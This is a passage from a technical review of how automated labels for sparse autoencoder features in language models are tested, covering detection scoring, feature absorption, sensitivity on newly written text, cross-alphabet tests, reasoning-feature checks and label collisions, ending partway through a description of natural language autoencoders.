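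One feature had a label, written from its strongest activations, about buffers in the sense of something that separates or protects. That label's detection score was 0.74. A label written from examples across the feature's whole activation range added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and scored 0.93. The feature seems to respond at least partly to a string of letters rather than to the meaning the first label described.

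Using examples from the whole range can also make a label worse. For another feature, the strongest activations led to a label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89. Examples from across the range led to a label about tokens that "often precede or succeed prepositions, articles, and words that signal possession or quantity", which scored 0.54. Neither way of choosing examples is reliably better for an individual feature, so it makes sense to write both labels and score them on fresh texts.

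### How often labels pass

For several hundred features of Gemma 2 9B, the median detection score was 0.74, and the middle half of the labels scored between 0.63 and 0.85. Labels assigned to features at random scored 0.51. Most labels are therefore informative, but for half of them the judge misclassified more than a quarter of the texts, even though the negatives were random and so easy to rule out.

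A stricter cut-off removes most labels. Shen (2026), in *SAE-Audit*, wanted named features for predicting whether clinical trials would finish, and needed names that a doctor could rely on. He used an SAE with 65,536 features, trained on Llama 3.1 8B, and 20,000 passages about who may join a trial. DeepSeek-v4-flash proposed a name for each feature that was active often enough. The same model, given only the name, then had to pick out the passages on which the feature was active from a set it hadn't used for naming. Shen scored its choices with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

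$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}} .$$

Here $TP$ counts the active passages the judge picked and $FN$ those it missed, while $FP$ counts the inactive passages it picked and $TN$ those it did not pick. Perfect choices give an MCC of 1, and guessing gives about 0. If half the passages are active and the judge makes equally many errors of each kind, an MCC of 0.7 means it classified 85% of the passages correctly.

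Of 11,082 named features, 1,772 (16%) scored at least 0.7. The rest scored lower, though someone could still have put their names in a database. Failing the test doesn't prove that a name is useless, since a name that scores 0.69 also fails, and passing applies only to passages about eligibility for trials. A cut-off also favors names that scored well by chance on the test passages, so some of the 1,772 would probably fall below 0.7 on new passages.

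In Shen's system, the prediction still depends on the feature's activation, and readers use the name only to interpret that activation. Other systems discard the feature and keep only its description. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies how much of people's taste in stories, jokes, software and other work can be put into words. One of its four methods for finding criteria trains an SAE, keeps the features that best predict which texts people preferred, and has a language model describe what the texts with those features have in common. A language model or a program then applies the description as a metric to new texts.

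This replaces one computed quantity with another. The feature may predict people's preferences well, but the metric built from its label will do so only if the label describes what the feature responds to. Spangher and colleagues improve their metrics with a fidelity measure that checks whether repeated runs of the judge agree, whether someone could reconstruct the instructions from the scores, and whether the judge correctly answers questions with known answers, such as how many question marks a text contains. These are good checks of whether the judge applies a description consistently, but a judge could pass all three with a description that doesn't fit the original feature. Detecting that requires comparing the judge's scores with the feature's activations on the same texts.

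### Repairing labels with an agent

Scores say little about what is wrong with a label. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne read the labels of the first 50 features in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B and compared them with labels they had written themselves. They had used Delphi, EleutherAI's software for the labelling and scoring methods described above. They judged 19 of the 50 labels (38%) faulty:

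- 7 were too broad or too narrow.
- 7 described the text that triggers the feature, although the feature was better described by its effect on the next token.
- 2 were wrong. One feature had a label about "short substrings" but responded to tokens ending in "u".
- 3 were unclear or too long. One took 89 words to describe what Parkhamchuk and Payne put in 14.

With a sample of 50, the true rate for this SAE could plausibly be from about 26% to 52%. The figure also includes labels that may be accurate, such as an 89-word one. Nine labels (18%), those in the first and third groups, clearly fail to describe the feature's trigger.

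Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to write better labels. It could form a hypothesis about a feature, write and test sentences that should or should not activate it, increase the feature's activation while the model generated text, and score and revise its own label. The agent used Claude Haiku 4.5 and cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. The table gives average scores for the 27 features that had labels from all three sources.

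| Who wrote the label | Detection | Fuzzing | Similarity of meaning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| The agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

The agent did no better than the standard procedure, and the experts, who could also run experiments on the features, did much worse. Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the experts' labels were the best of the three by the criteria they had set out, and that they scored lower for that reason. One feature fires on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". An expert wrote exactly that and got a detection score of 59%, while Delphi wrote "The phrase 'so far'" and got 97.5%. If most of the firings in the test were on "so far", the shorter label lost little by leaving out the rest, and a judge could apply it easily.

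This explanation would account for the pattern in the table, where the experts fell far behind on the two scores that require a judge to apply the label but almost tied on similarity of meaning, which doesn't. But the similarity score agreed least with people's ratings, so the near tie isn't strong evidence that the expert labels were good. Parkhamchuk and Payne also decided what a good label was. One expert label scored about 30% on detection. A judge that was only confused by the wording would score near 50%, so something about that label consistently led the judge to the wrong answer.

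The score's effect on the labels is clearer in the agent's records. On one feature, the agent tested four theories, then reworded the label 45 times to gain two percentage points, without investigating further. It rarely used its tool for turning features up, because knowing a feature's effect on the output doesn't help a judge predict where the feature fires. A simple script that tried several kinds of label and kept the highest-scoring one beat both the agent and Delphi. When a score is the target, a researcher needs a separate test, on different texts and preferably of a different kind, to find out whether the labels have improved.

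### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

A high score for a label does not by itself show that the model has learned the concept. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by replacing the weights of Pythia language models, which had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers, so that the resulting models had learned nothing. They trained SAEs on the activations of both the original and the randomized models, had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features from each SAE, and scored the labels by fuzzing.

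In many settings, the scores for randomized models were close to those for trained ones, and the difference narrowed as the models grew. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so the same word got a different input each time it appeared. Labels for this control scored near chance.

The control suggests that the high scores come from the words in the input. In a randomized model, the word "stop" still enters as the same list of numbers every time. Random layers scramble the list, but in a similar way whenever the word occurs, so an SAE can learn a direction that picks it out. "Stop" then appears in all of the feature's examples, and the labelling model writes a correct label.

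Heap and colleagues checked how far each feature concentrated on particular tokens by computing the entropy

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k ,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $k$, measured over its strongest examples. A feature that fires on a single token has an entropy of zero. In trained models, the entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as it would if later features responded to ideas that many different words can express. In randomized models it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way.

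An individual label can still be correct. If a feature fires only on "stop", then "the word 'stop'" describes it, whether or not the network has been trained. But a high score doesn't show that the model has learned anything about stopping. A high average over thousands of labels also doesn't show that an SAE's features reflect what the model has learned, because an SAE trained on a useless model might have nearly the same average.

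The difference matters most when a label names something abstract. A feature labeled "deception" might respond only to words such as "lie", "fake" and "trick". Random negatives rarely contain those words, so the label would score well. To find out whether the feature responds to more than these words, a tester can search the recorded text for innocent uses of them, such as "lie down" or "a card trick", and for accounts of deception that avoid them.

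Other researchers have randomized the features instead of the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that these random baselines were competitive with a fully trained SAE on four common measures. Shen found a clearer difference when he repeated his naming test on SAE features, ordinary neurons and random directions from the same layer, all selected by a statistical model for predicting trial completion. In the easier version of the test, the judge had to find the passages on which the feature was most active. In the harder version, it also had to find some on which the feature was only weakly active.

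| Type of feature | Names that passed the easier test | Names that passed the harder test |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 46% | 25% |
| Neurons | 25% | 7% |
| Random directions | 20% | 4% |

The 46% pass rate is higher than the 16% above because it covers only the selected features. One random direction in five got a name that passed the easier test, so a pass is weak evidence that the SAE found anything special. Including weak activations widened the gap between SAE features and random directions from a factor of about two to about six.

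Shen also ran a comparison without any generated labels. Experts had marked 167 attributes, such as pregnancy or allergy, in descriptions of 1,000 trials. For each attribute, he chose the feature that best detected it in half of the trials and tested that feature on the other half. SAE features detected 58 attributes with an F1 above 0.5, compared with 19 for random directions and 5 for neurons.

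### Wrong label or incoherent feature

A label may score low because it misdescribes something definite that the feature responds to, in which case a better label would solve the problem. The feature may instead fire on texts with nothing in common, and then no short label will work.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, separate a feature's interpretability from the quality of its label by testing the feature without one. A judge sees five short texts, four of which activate the feature, and has to find the fifth, the intruder, which activates some other feature instead. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time, and a judge can do better only if the other four texts have something recognizable in common.

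Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 features of a small language model and found the intruder 64% of the time. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and under 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results correlated with theirs at 0.83, so a language model can do most of the scoring.

If the intruder is easy to find but the label has a low detection score, the problem is more likely to be the label than the feature. If both scores are low, rewriting the label probably won't help, though it may if the feature depends on something further back than the 32 tokens the judge can see, or has a clear effect on the output but no clear trigger. A judge can also get a high intruder score with only a vague understanding of the feature, because a text about something else is easy to pick out from four that contain "stop", just as a broad label can score well against random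 negatives.

A variation on the task checks whether a feature means the same thing at different strengths. All five texts activate the feature, but four come from the strongest tenth of its range and one from the weakest. Llama 3.1 70B identified the weakly activating text 51% of the time. For many features, then, the weakest activations look different from the strongest, and a label written from the strongest may not cover them.

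In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) relied on human judgment to look for the source of the fault. They mention an earlier tool, FADE, that uses four automatic measures to separate bad descriptions from defective features. Three language models each wrote a label for all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Three researchers with interpretability experience then worked separately, each spending about two hours comparing labels with examples and sorting features into five categories.

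| Category | Where the fault lies | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | No fault found | 51.3% | 46.2% | 44.7% |
| Missed syntax: the labels omit a surface pattern, such as a shared word ending | Label | 0.4% | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| Missed context: the labels omit a shared topic or tone | Label | 4.5% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Noisy activation: the examples have no coherent pattern | Feature | 43.5% | 45.0% | 46.5% |
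| Incoherent splitting: two features divide one concept arbitrarily | Feature | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

One pair of features in the last category split words that begin with "sta". The first fired on "station", "static" and "Stanford" but not on "state", and the second fired on "state". Both labels were accurate, and the first expert noticed the arbitrary boundary only by comparing the two features.

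By these figures, the feature is at fault five to nine times as often as the label. However, each expert assigned final categories by hand to only 85 to 106 features, and software trained on their decisions sorted the rest. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a reference set of 233 features, which one of them had categorized with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The experts' decisions reached a macro-F1 of 0.60 to 0.65, and the software's only 0.23 to 0.29. The experts had deliberately looked at difficult features, so the software probably did better on the rest, but the percentages for the small categories are still unreliable. Expert 2 attributed about 17 times as many features to missed syntax as expert 1 did.

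The large share of noisy features is more believable because all three experts found it independently. It is much higher than the one in seven features that Paulo and Belrose could hardly interpret, but they studied a different model and counted a feature as interpretable if its examples were recognizably related, even if nobody could say how. Kim and colleagues also say that features best described by their effect on the output may need their own category. The experts may have called some of these features noisy.

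Kim and colleagues also tested replacing the experts with an automatic rule that used only the label scores and the similarity between features. The rule correctly identified 10% of the noisy features in the reference set and put 58% of them in the well-explained category, while the experts' sessions identified 67% to 87%. The rule was a weak baseline because it accepted labels with an average score above 0.35, although a judge who guesses would get about 0.5. A higher cut-off would have rejected more of the noisy features, but also some accurate labels that the judge found hard to apply.

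## Testing a label on newly written text

A labeling model gets only texts on which the feature fired, so its label can't reflect texts where the feature should have fired but didn't. A feature labeled "harmful requests" could fail to fire on half of all harmful requests, even if every example used to label it was a harmful request. Detection scores with random negatives would rarely reveal such low sensitivity. To measure it, we need texts that contain the concept, whether or not the feature fires on them. The quickest way to get these texts is to have a language model write them.

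### Writing new texts from the examples

If a neuron stays silent on sentences written from its label, as some did in the audit by Huang and colleagues, either the label is wrong or the neuron responds unreliably to the right concept, and the test can't separate these explanations. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, left the label out, so that their test measures only how reliable the feature is:

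1. Run the model on 2 million tokens of text and collect 15 passages on which the feature fires, including its ten strongest. Cut each one down to the firing token and ten tokens on either side.
2. Show the passages to GPT-4.1-mini with the firing tokens marked. Ask for new passages that keep whatever the examples have in common and vary only in the ways the examples vary.
3. Run the model on ten of the new passages.
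4. Record the share on which the feature fires.

One feature activates on "watermelon", for example in a sentence about the price of Densuke watermelons. A new passage written for this feature describes someone craving watermelon during pregnancy. In early trials, adding a feature's label to the prompt for writing new passages made them less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues think this was because some labels were too general.

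A high score doesn't mean the existing label is right. The feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" would probably score close to 1 even if its label were "the word 'stop'", because its examples all contain those phrases and the new passages would too. Checking the label requires texts written from the label rather than from the feature's examples.

Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 of the roughly one million features in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, and 2,061 of the sampled features met their conditions for testing. Most scored well. But of the 1,347 whose labels also scored high (at least 0.9) on a standard prediction test, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Ten passages per feature give only a rough estimate. A feature that fires on 70% of such passages overall has about a 15% chance of firing on five or fewer of ten, so some of the 82 probably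 scored low by chance.

Average sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, falling from 0.92 to 0.94 for those with about 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. The decline remained after adjusting for how often features fire, and it also appeared in smaller SAEs of seven different designs. These averages leave out features that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples and features that stopped firing on their own examples once these were shortened. Those exclusions removed 51% of the features examined in the smaller SAEs and 79% in the largest.

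### Whether the new text contains the concept

A feature may fail to activate on the new passages because GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote them, misinterpreted the examples. In that case, the feature is behaving correctly.

To check this, Tian and colleagues had people compare 102 passages with the examples for a feature, without telling them where each passage came from. There were 62 new passages that had failed to activate the feature, 24 real passages that did activate it, and 16 written for other features. The raters called 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the real ones, and judged only one of the 62 unrelated. They rated all 16 passages for other features as unrelated or weakly related. At least one rater was an author, but the blinding and the two comparison groups make this fairly good evidence that the failures were not the writer's fault.

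The test would be too easy if the writer had copied the examples. New passages shared a run of five or more tokens with an example 3.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for pairs of real examples.

Position is a smaller problem. In about 30% of the new passages, five or fewer tokens came before the word that should have activated the feature, and features failed more often on these passages. Eight features with high-scoring labels never fired on their new passages, and the word's early position may be the reason for three of them.

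Human ratings can't rule out that the feature responds reliably to some pattern in the examples that neither the writer nor the raters noticed. If it does, it would be wrong to call the feature unreliable, but anyone who relies on a label based on the noticeable pattern will still miss cases.

### The same sentence in two alphabets

People write Serbian in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a fixed rule converts one into the other, so a text's alphabet can be changed without changing its meaning. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used this to test labels for features of Gemma 3 27B.

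Karne started with 300 sentences that professional translators had translated into Serbian and Russian. Claude Opus 4.6 reworded the English versions and translated the rewordings. Native speakers then checked whether the rewordings kept the meaning and sounded natural, and corrected those that did not. They accepted 96% of the English rewordings unchanged, 91% of the Russian ones and 71% of the Serbian ones.

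To find features that respond to meaning, Karne chose those that fired on both an English sentence and its reworded Russian version, which differ in language, alphabet and phrasing. A language model then removed features whose labels described spelling, formatting or a particular language. The table shows how often the remaining features failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence.

| Layer (of 62) | English, reworded | Russian, original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
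|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, features missed the Serbian versions about four times as often as the reworded English ones. Part of that gap comes from how the features were chosen, since each had already fired on an English and a Russian version of the sentence. That choice can't explain the difference between the two Serbian columns, which grows from almost nothing at layer 16 to a factor of 1.35 at layer 53. Karne suggests that the model saw less Cyrillic Serbian in training, which fits what is known about web text but hasn't been tested.

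The study recorded activations only at the last token of each sentence, so a feature that fired earlier in the sentence but not at that token counted as a miss. The miss rates therefore apply only to that position, and a monitor that read every token might have lower miss rates.

Karne used labels from two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the results barely differed. At layer 53, the ratio of Cyrillic to Latin misses was 1.35 with Sonnet's labels and 1.36 with Gemini's. This agreement is less informative than it looks, because the labels only determined which features stayed in the test, not whether those features fired. Keeping all the features gave similar ratios.

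### Right about the examples, wrong elsewhere

To see whether the labels were bad, Karne read 60 cases in which a feature had missed a Serbian sentence. In 55 of them (92%), the label at least partly described the feature's strongest examples. But the labeled concept was at least partly present in only 35 of the missed sentences (58%). Karne was the only judge and knew which alphabet each miss came from, so these shares are approximate.

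In the other 25 cases, the labeled concept was absent from the English, Russian and Serbian versions of the sentence. If the label was right, the feature should not have fired on any of them, so the error was that it fired on the English and Russian versions. A feature labeled "emergency preparedness" fired on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, and one labeled "access to resources" fired on a sentence about flush toilets in the ancient city of Harappa. These are failures of precision, but the miss rates in the table combine them with failures of sensitivity, so subtracting a miss rate from 100% doesn't give a label's sensitivity.

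A label can fit every example and still fail in both ways because the examples share more than one property. Sonnet labelled one feature "Olympic athletes", and Gemini labelled it "Olympic athletes and comebacks". If the feature's strongest examples are all in English, "Olympic athletes in English text" fits them equally well, and "competitive sport" might too. The examples can't show which description is right, and a labelling model asked for a few words will leave out properties that seem too obvious, such as the language. The Olympic athletes feature fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian.

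Karne proposes drawing the examples from several languages, but the examples could still share other properties, such as a formal style.

### Feature absorption

Sometimes a feature misses cases because another feature activates on them instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, called this "feature absorption" and studied it with spelling, where nobody needs to judge whether a concept such as "starts with S" is present.

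In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S. It fires on most of them but not on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Its direction contains about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as feature 6510's does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly the same amount of that direction.

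Chanin and colleagues then asked the model for the first letter of "short" and switched off one feature at a time. Switching off feature 1085 reduced the model's preference for S far more than switching off any other. Switching it off had no significant effect once they had removed the "starts with S" part from its direction. The model therefore had the information that "short" starts with S, but the feature labeled "starts with S" didn't carry it.

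The SAE's training objective encourages this. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $w$ the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The model's activations for "short" are $s+w$. An SAE with one feature for each direction needs both features at strength 1, so the penalty on active features is 2. Now suppose that the "short" feature also adds a share $\delta$ of $s$, and that the "starts with S" feature fires less by the same amount:

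$$(1-\delta)\,s + 1\cdot(w+\delta s) = s+w .$$

The copy is still perfect, but the penalty has fallen to $2-\delta$. It is lowest at $\delta=1$, where the "starts with S" feature no longer fires on "short". In an artificial dataset made by Chanin and colleagues, the broad concept occurred in 25% of inputs and the narrow one in 5%, always together with the broad one. By the formula, full absorption lowers the average penalty from 0.30 to 0.25, and an SAE trained on this data did learn to absorb. When the two concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned a separate feature for each.

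After absorption, the label "starts with S" still correctly describes what the feature adds to the copy, but not when the feature fires. Examples of text where the feature fires don't reveal the problem, because "short" never appears among them.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in SAEs that were larger or had fewer features active at once. This may partly explain why sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs in the experiments by Tian and colleagues. Chanin and colleagues' method probably undercounts absorption, since it requires the main feature to be completely inactive and a single other feature to have a dominant effect. It also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it answers. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, instead measures how much each feature contributes to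 the "starts with S" direction, so it can cover all layers.

### How many misses absorption explains

Later work suggests that absorption is not simply a narrow concept taking cases from a broader one. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found 7,067 absorbing features in 31 SAEs and compared the tokens each one fired on with those of the letter feature it replaced. Every absorbing feature also fired on tokens where the letter feature did not, and about half of the tokens they fired on didn't start with the letter.

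In one SAE, the feature for S missed 682 test tokens that start with S. Other features had absorbed 486 of these, and one of those features accounted for 306. That feature fires on "st" anywhere in a token, including "isStatic" and "RestController", so only 56% of the tokens it fires on start with S. Both features fit tokens such as "stasis", and the SAE used the more specific one for them.

Across all the SAEs in the study, absorption explained only 19% of the missed tokens. Some SAEs had no proper feature for a letter. In other cases, the model itself represented the first letter only weakly, as with many Indonesian verbs. A missed token is evidence of absorption only if another feature has supplied the missing direction.

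The feature for a letter also usually fired on many tokens with that letter in second place, which its label did not cover, so "has this letter near the start" would be a better description. A test with equal numbers of tokens from each group hid much of this problem. "Contains the letter" scored 0.78 on such a test, but every simple description scored only 0.55 to 0.65 on the model's whole vocabulary.

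*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang et al., 2026) extends the absorption test from spelling to families of related concepts and finds a similar problem with word lists such as weekdays and months. In 60% of the pairs compared, the feature for the list mostly fired where the feature for its broader group, such as time, did not. For random subsets of the group, the figure was 13%. A feature labeled "time" might therefore miss many of the weekdays.

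*HiPACE* (2026) tries to predict when an SAE will give up on separate features for related concepts such as apple, banana and pear, and represent them all by a shared "fruit" direction. It also calls this absorption, although here the broad feature takes over from the narrow ones. In its idealized model, the two solutions cost the same when the penalty constant is

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1},$$

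where $k$ is the number of related concepts present at once and $\alpha$ is the size of what distinguishes each from the shared direction. With two concepts and $\alpha=0.5$, this gives 0.5. A larger penalty favors the shared direction, and a label for just one of the fruits would then be too narrow.

### Inserting the words without the concept

The tests so far mostly check whether the feature fails to activate on text that contains the concept. Testers can also check whether it activates when the concept is absent, by putting words that often accompany the concept into unrelated text.

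*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to features that supposedly detect reasoning. It is by a different team from the one behind Eureka. Researchers often find such features by comparing activations on worked solutions and ordinary text. But worked solutions also contain many words such as "wait" and "let", and a feature that responds only to those words would pass the comparison.

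The sparsity penalty may favor such features. Suppose that "wait" adds a single direction of strength 1, while everything else about the reasoning is spread over 100 directions with a typical strength of 0.1 each. In the idealized case that Ma and colleagues analyze, the penalty lowers every strength by $\lambda/2$ and sets any strength below $\lambda/2$ to zero. With $\lambda=0.4$, the direction for "wait" keeps a strength of 0.8, and about 95 of the other 100 are set to zero.

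For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from web text. They found the words that activated each feature most and inserted a few of them into web text. In each of the 22 combinations, this significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features. The table adds up the 14 combinations in the main results. It measures each effect as the rise in average activation divided by the standard deviation.

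| Effect of inserting the words | Number of results | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Large (0.8 or more) | 614 | 44% |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 167 | 12% |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 255 | 18% |
| Negligible or not significant | 364 | 26% |

Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting the words and counted the strongest effect for each feature, which makes an effect easier to find. The small effects are also weak evidence against a label, because a feature could respond slightly to "therefore" and still respond mainly to reasoning. The large effects are harder to reconcile with a label, because scattering three words through a web page doesn't turn it into an argument.

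For 248 of the results with negligible effects, Gemini 3 Pro then proposed what the feature might be detecting and wrote two kinds of text to test the idea. The first kind contained the suspected pattern but no reasoning, and counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature to more than half of the feature's highest level on the reasoning samples. The second kind reworded reasoning that had strongly activated the feature, and counted as a counterexample if activation fell below 5% of that level. Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop early once it had three counterexamples of each kind.

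None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini's confidence was high for 236 of the rejections. Many of the features responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or formal phrases like "We are given".

The result of zero out of 248 partly reflects how demanding the test was. A search that continues until it finds a few counterexamples can reject a feature that matches its label 95% of the time. To interpret the zero, we would need to know how many features with uncontroversial labels pass the same test. The counterexamples also depend on what Gemini counts as reasoning, which is less clear-cut than whether a word starts with S. For example, a recipe that begins "Let's break down the steps" arguably contains some planning.

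The findings are strong evidence that a difference in average activation does not justify calling any of these features a "reasoning" feature. SAEs could still contain information about reasoning. Ma and colleagues note that it could be spread over many features, in which case testing one feature at a time would miss it.

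## Testing whether a label picks out one feature

The tests so far compare a label with one feature at a time, so a label can pass them and still fit a hundred other features equally well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, uses the term "descriptive collision" for cases where several features carry the same label. In a public collection of 722 hand-labelled features from two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, McCann found only 235 different labels. The most common one, "plural nouns", covers 101 features, and 82% of the features share their label with at least one other.

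The paper's counts for the two models add up to 747, and the one duplicate it mentions doesn't explain the difference from 722. The figures may therefore be slightly off, but not by enough to change the overall result.

### How much a label narrows the choice

McCann measures the ambiguity in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates, so picking one feature out of $N$ takes $\log_2 N$ bits. If $n_a$ features carry label $a$, someone who has read that label still needs $\log_2 n_a$ bits to find the right one. On average, the labels therefore supply

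$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a .$$

Suppose there are eight features, four labelled "plural nouns" and four with labels of their own. Identifying one of eight equally likely features takes 3 bits. After reading the label, identifying one of the "plural nouns" features takes 2 more bits, and identifying any of the others takes none. That averages 1 bit across the eight features, so the labels provide an average of 2 of the 3 bits.

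Identifying one of 722 equally likely features takes $\log_2 722 = 9.50$ bits. The labels supply 6.65 bits, or 70%, and leave 2.85, equivalent to choosing among $2^{2.85}$, or about seven, equally likely features. The label "Plural nouns", shared by 101 features, accounts for $\frac{101}{722}\log_2 101 = 0.93$ of the remaining bits, or about a third.

The measure compares only the text of the labels, so it counts "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) as different. A labeller could reach 100% by adding a random word to every label. In that respect, 70% is too high. But the measure also leaves out the notes that the researchers attached to 70 of the features, and some of those notes narrow "plural nouns" features to "algebra contexts" or "scientific contexts".

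The features were also not a random sample. Thirteen of the 15 most common labels concern singular or plural words, so the collection covers one area of grammar in unusual depth. A random selection of the same size might contain fewer collisions, although a full SAE, with tens of thousands of features or more, could contain many more.

### Discrimination scoring

Detection scores can't reveal a collision because they depend only on the label and on where one feature fires. If two features have the same label and fire on the same texts, they get the same score. McCann proves this, though it follows almost immediately from how the score works.

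The proof applies only when two features fire on exactly the same texts, and features with the same label often fire on different ones. Suppose a feature labelled "plural nouns" fires only in algebra. Its label would score badly in a detection test that used plural nouns from recipes as hard negatives. Well-chosen negatives can therefore expose some collisions that random ones would rarely reveal.

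McCann's proposed remedy, discrimination scoring, tests a label against the features most similar to its own:

1. Record which texts in a large collection activate each feature.
2. For the feature being tested, find the eight others that overlap with it most. The overlap is the number of texts that activate both features, divided by the number that activate at least one.
3. For each of these neighbours, draw four pairs of texts. One text in each pair activates only the tested feature, and the other activates only the neighbour.
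4. Give a judge the tested feature's label and ask how likely the feature is to fire on each text.
5. Record the share of pairs in which the judge gives the higher probability to the text that activates the tested feature.

Suppose the feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" has a neighbour that fires on "stop" after "can't". The label "the word 'stop'" fits both texts in every pair, so the judge has to guess and the score is about 0.5. The full label, which specifies "don't" or "won't", scores 1.0.

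The neighbour's texts are the same kind of hard negative that EleutherAI proposed, so the method mainly adds a direct comparison within pairs. The method can't test two features that always fire together, because they provide no pairs to compare, and that is the only case the proof covers. McCann hasn't yet tried the method on real labels.

A correction that takes less work is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would become 0.009. This seems too crude to be useful, because an accurate label loses points whenever another feature gets the same label, and changing one word of the label avoids the penalty.

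### When a shared label causes trouble

Of the 106 labels that cover more than one feature, 60 occur in at least two layers. Many of these collisions may be harmless. For example, an earlier and a later layer may both need to represent that a noun is plural, in which case the same label is correct for both features. McCann accepts that some repetition is probably of this kind.

Each of the other 46 labels appears in only one layer, so this explanation doesn't cover them. Ten features at a single point in the network are labeled "she", and nine at a single point are labeled "he". The features that share a label may respond to the word in different contexts, as separate features do for the apostrophes in "I'll" and "don't", and the label would then be too broad.

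Whether it matters that several features share a label depends on how someone wants to use the feature. A detector for plural nouns needs a feature, or a group of features, with high precision and sensitivity for plural nouns, however many others share the label. But a researcher who writes that a model "uses its plural-noun feature" to choose "are" over "is" is making a claim about mechanism, and 101 features fit that description. Giving the feature's layer and serial number with the label lets readers look up which one the researcher means.

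### Collisions among automated labels

McCann expects automated labels to collide more often than human ones, because labelling models get fewer examples and write in a narrower style. That is plausible, but McCann didn't measure it, and nobody seems to have published a collision rate yet.

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that labels a feature without using any texts that activate it. The system adds the feature's decoder direction to the activations of Gemma 3 27B while the model processes a fixed instruction, and the model then generates the label. The researchers trained the model's later layers for this task on up to 48,000 existing labels from Neuronpedia, a public database of features.

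The system's labels agreed with the database's for 52% of new features whose existing labels had passed a quality filter, up from under 2% before training. Meng and colleagues point out that agreement doesn't show that either label is correct. The decoder direction determines what a feature adds to the model, but the system may have learned to guess what triggers the feature instead of describing that effect, because its training labels came from texts that trigger features.

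The system labelled one feature "lessons learned" and another "lessons", although their directions are almost unrelated (a cosine similarity of 0.09, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles). It labelled another pair "recent events and time" and "recent events", with a similarity of 0.18. Counting identical labels, as McCann did, would miss collisions like these. Meng and colleagues chose these pairs to illustrate a different point, so we can't tell from them how common collisions are.

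### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

The label "plural nouns" can be true of 101 features without identifying any of them. A text can also single out one activation while making false statements about it. This has become a practical problem with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA describes a model's whole list of activations at one token, rather than a single feature.

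It consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activations in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activations. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|_2^2 ,$$

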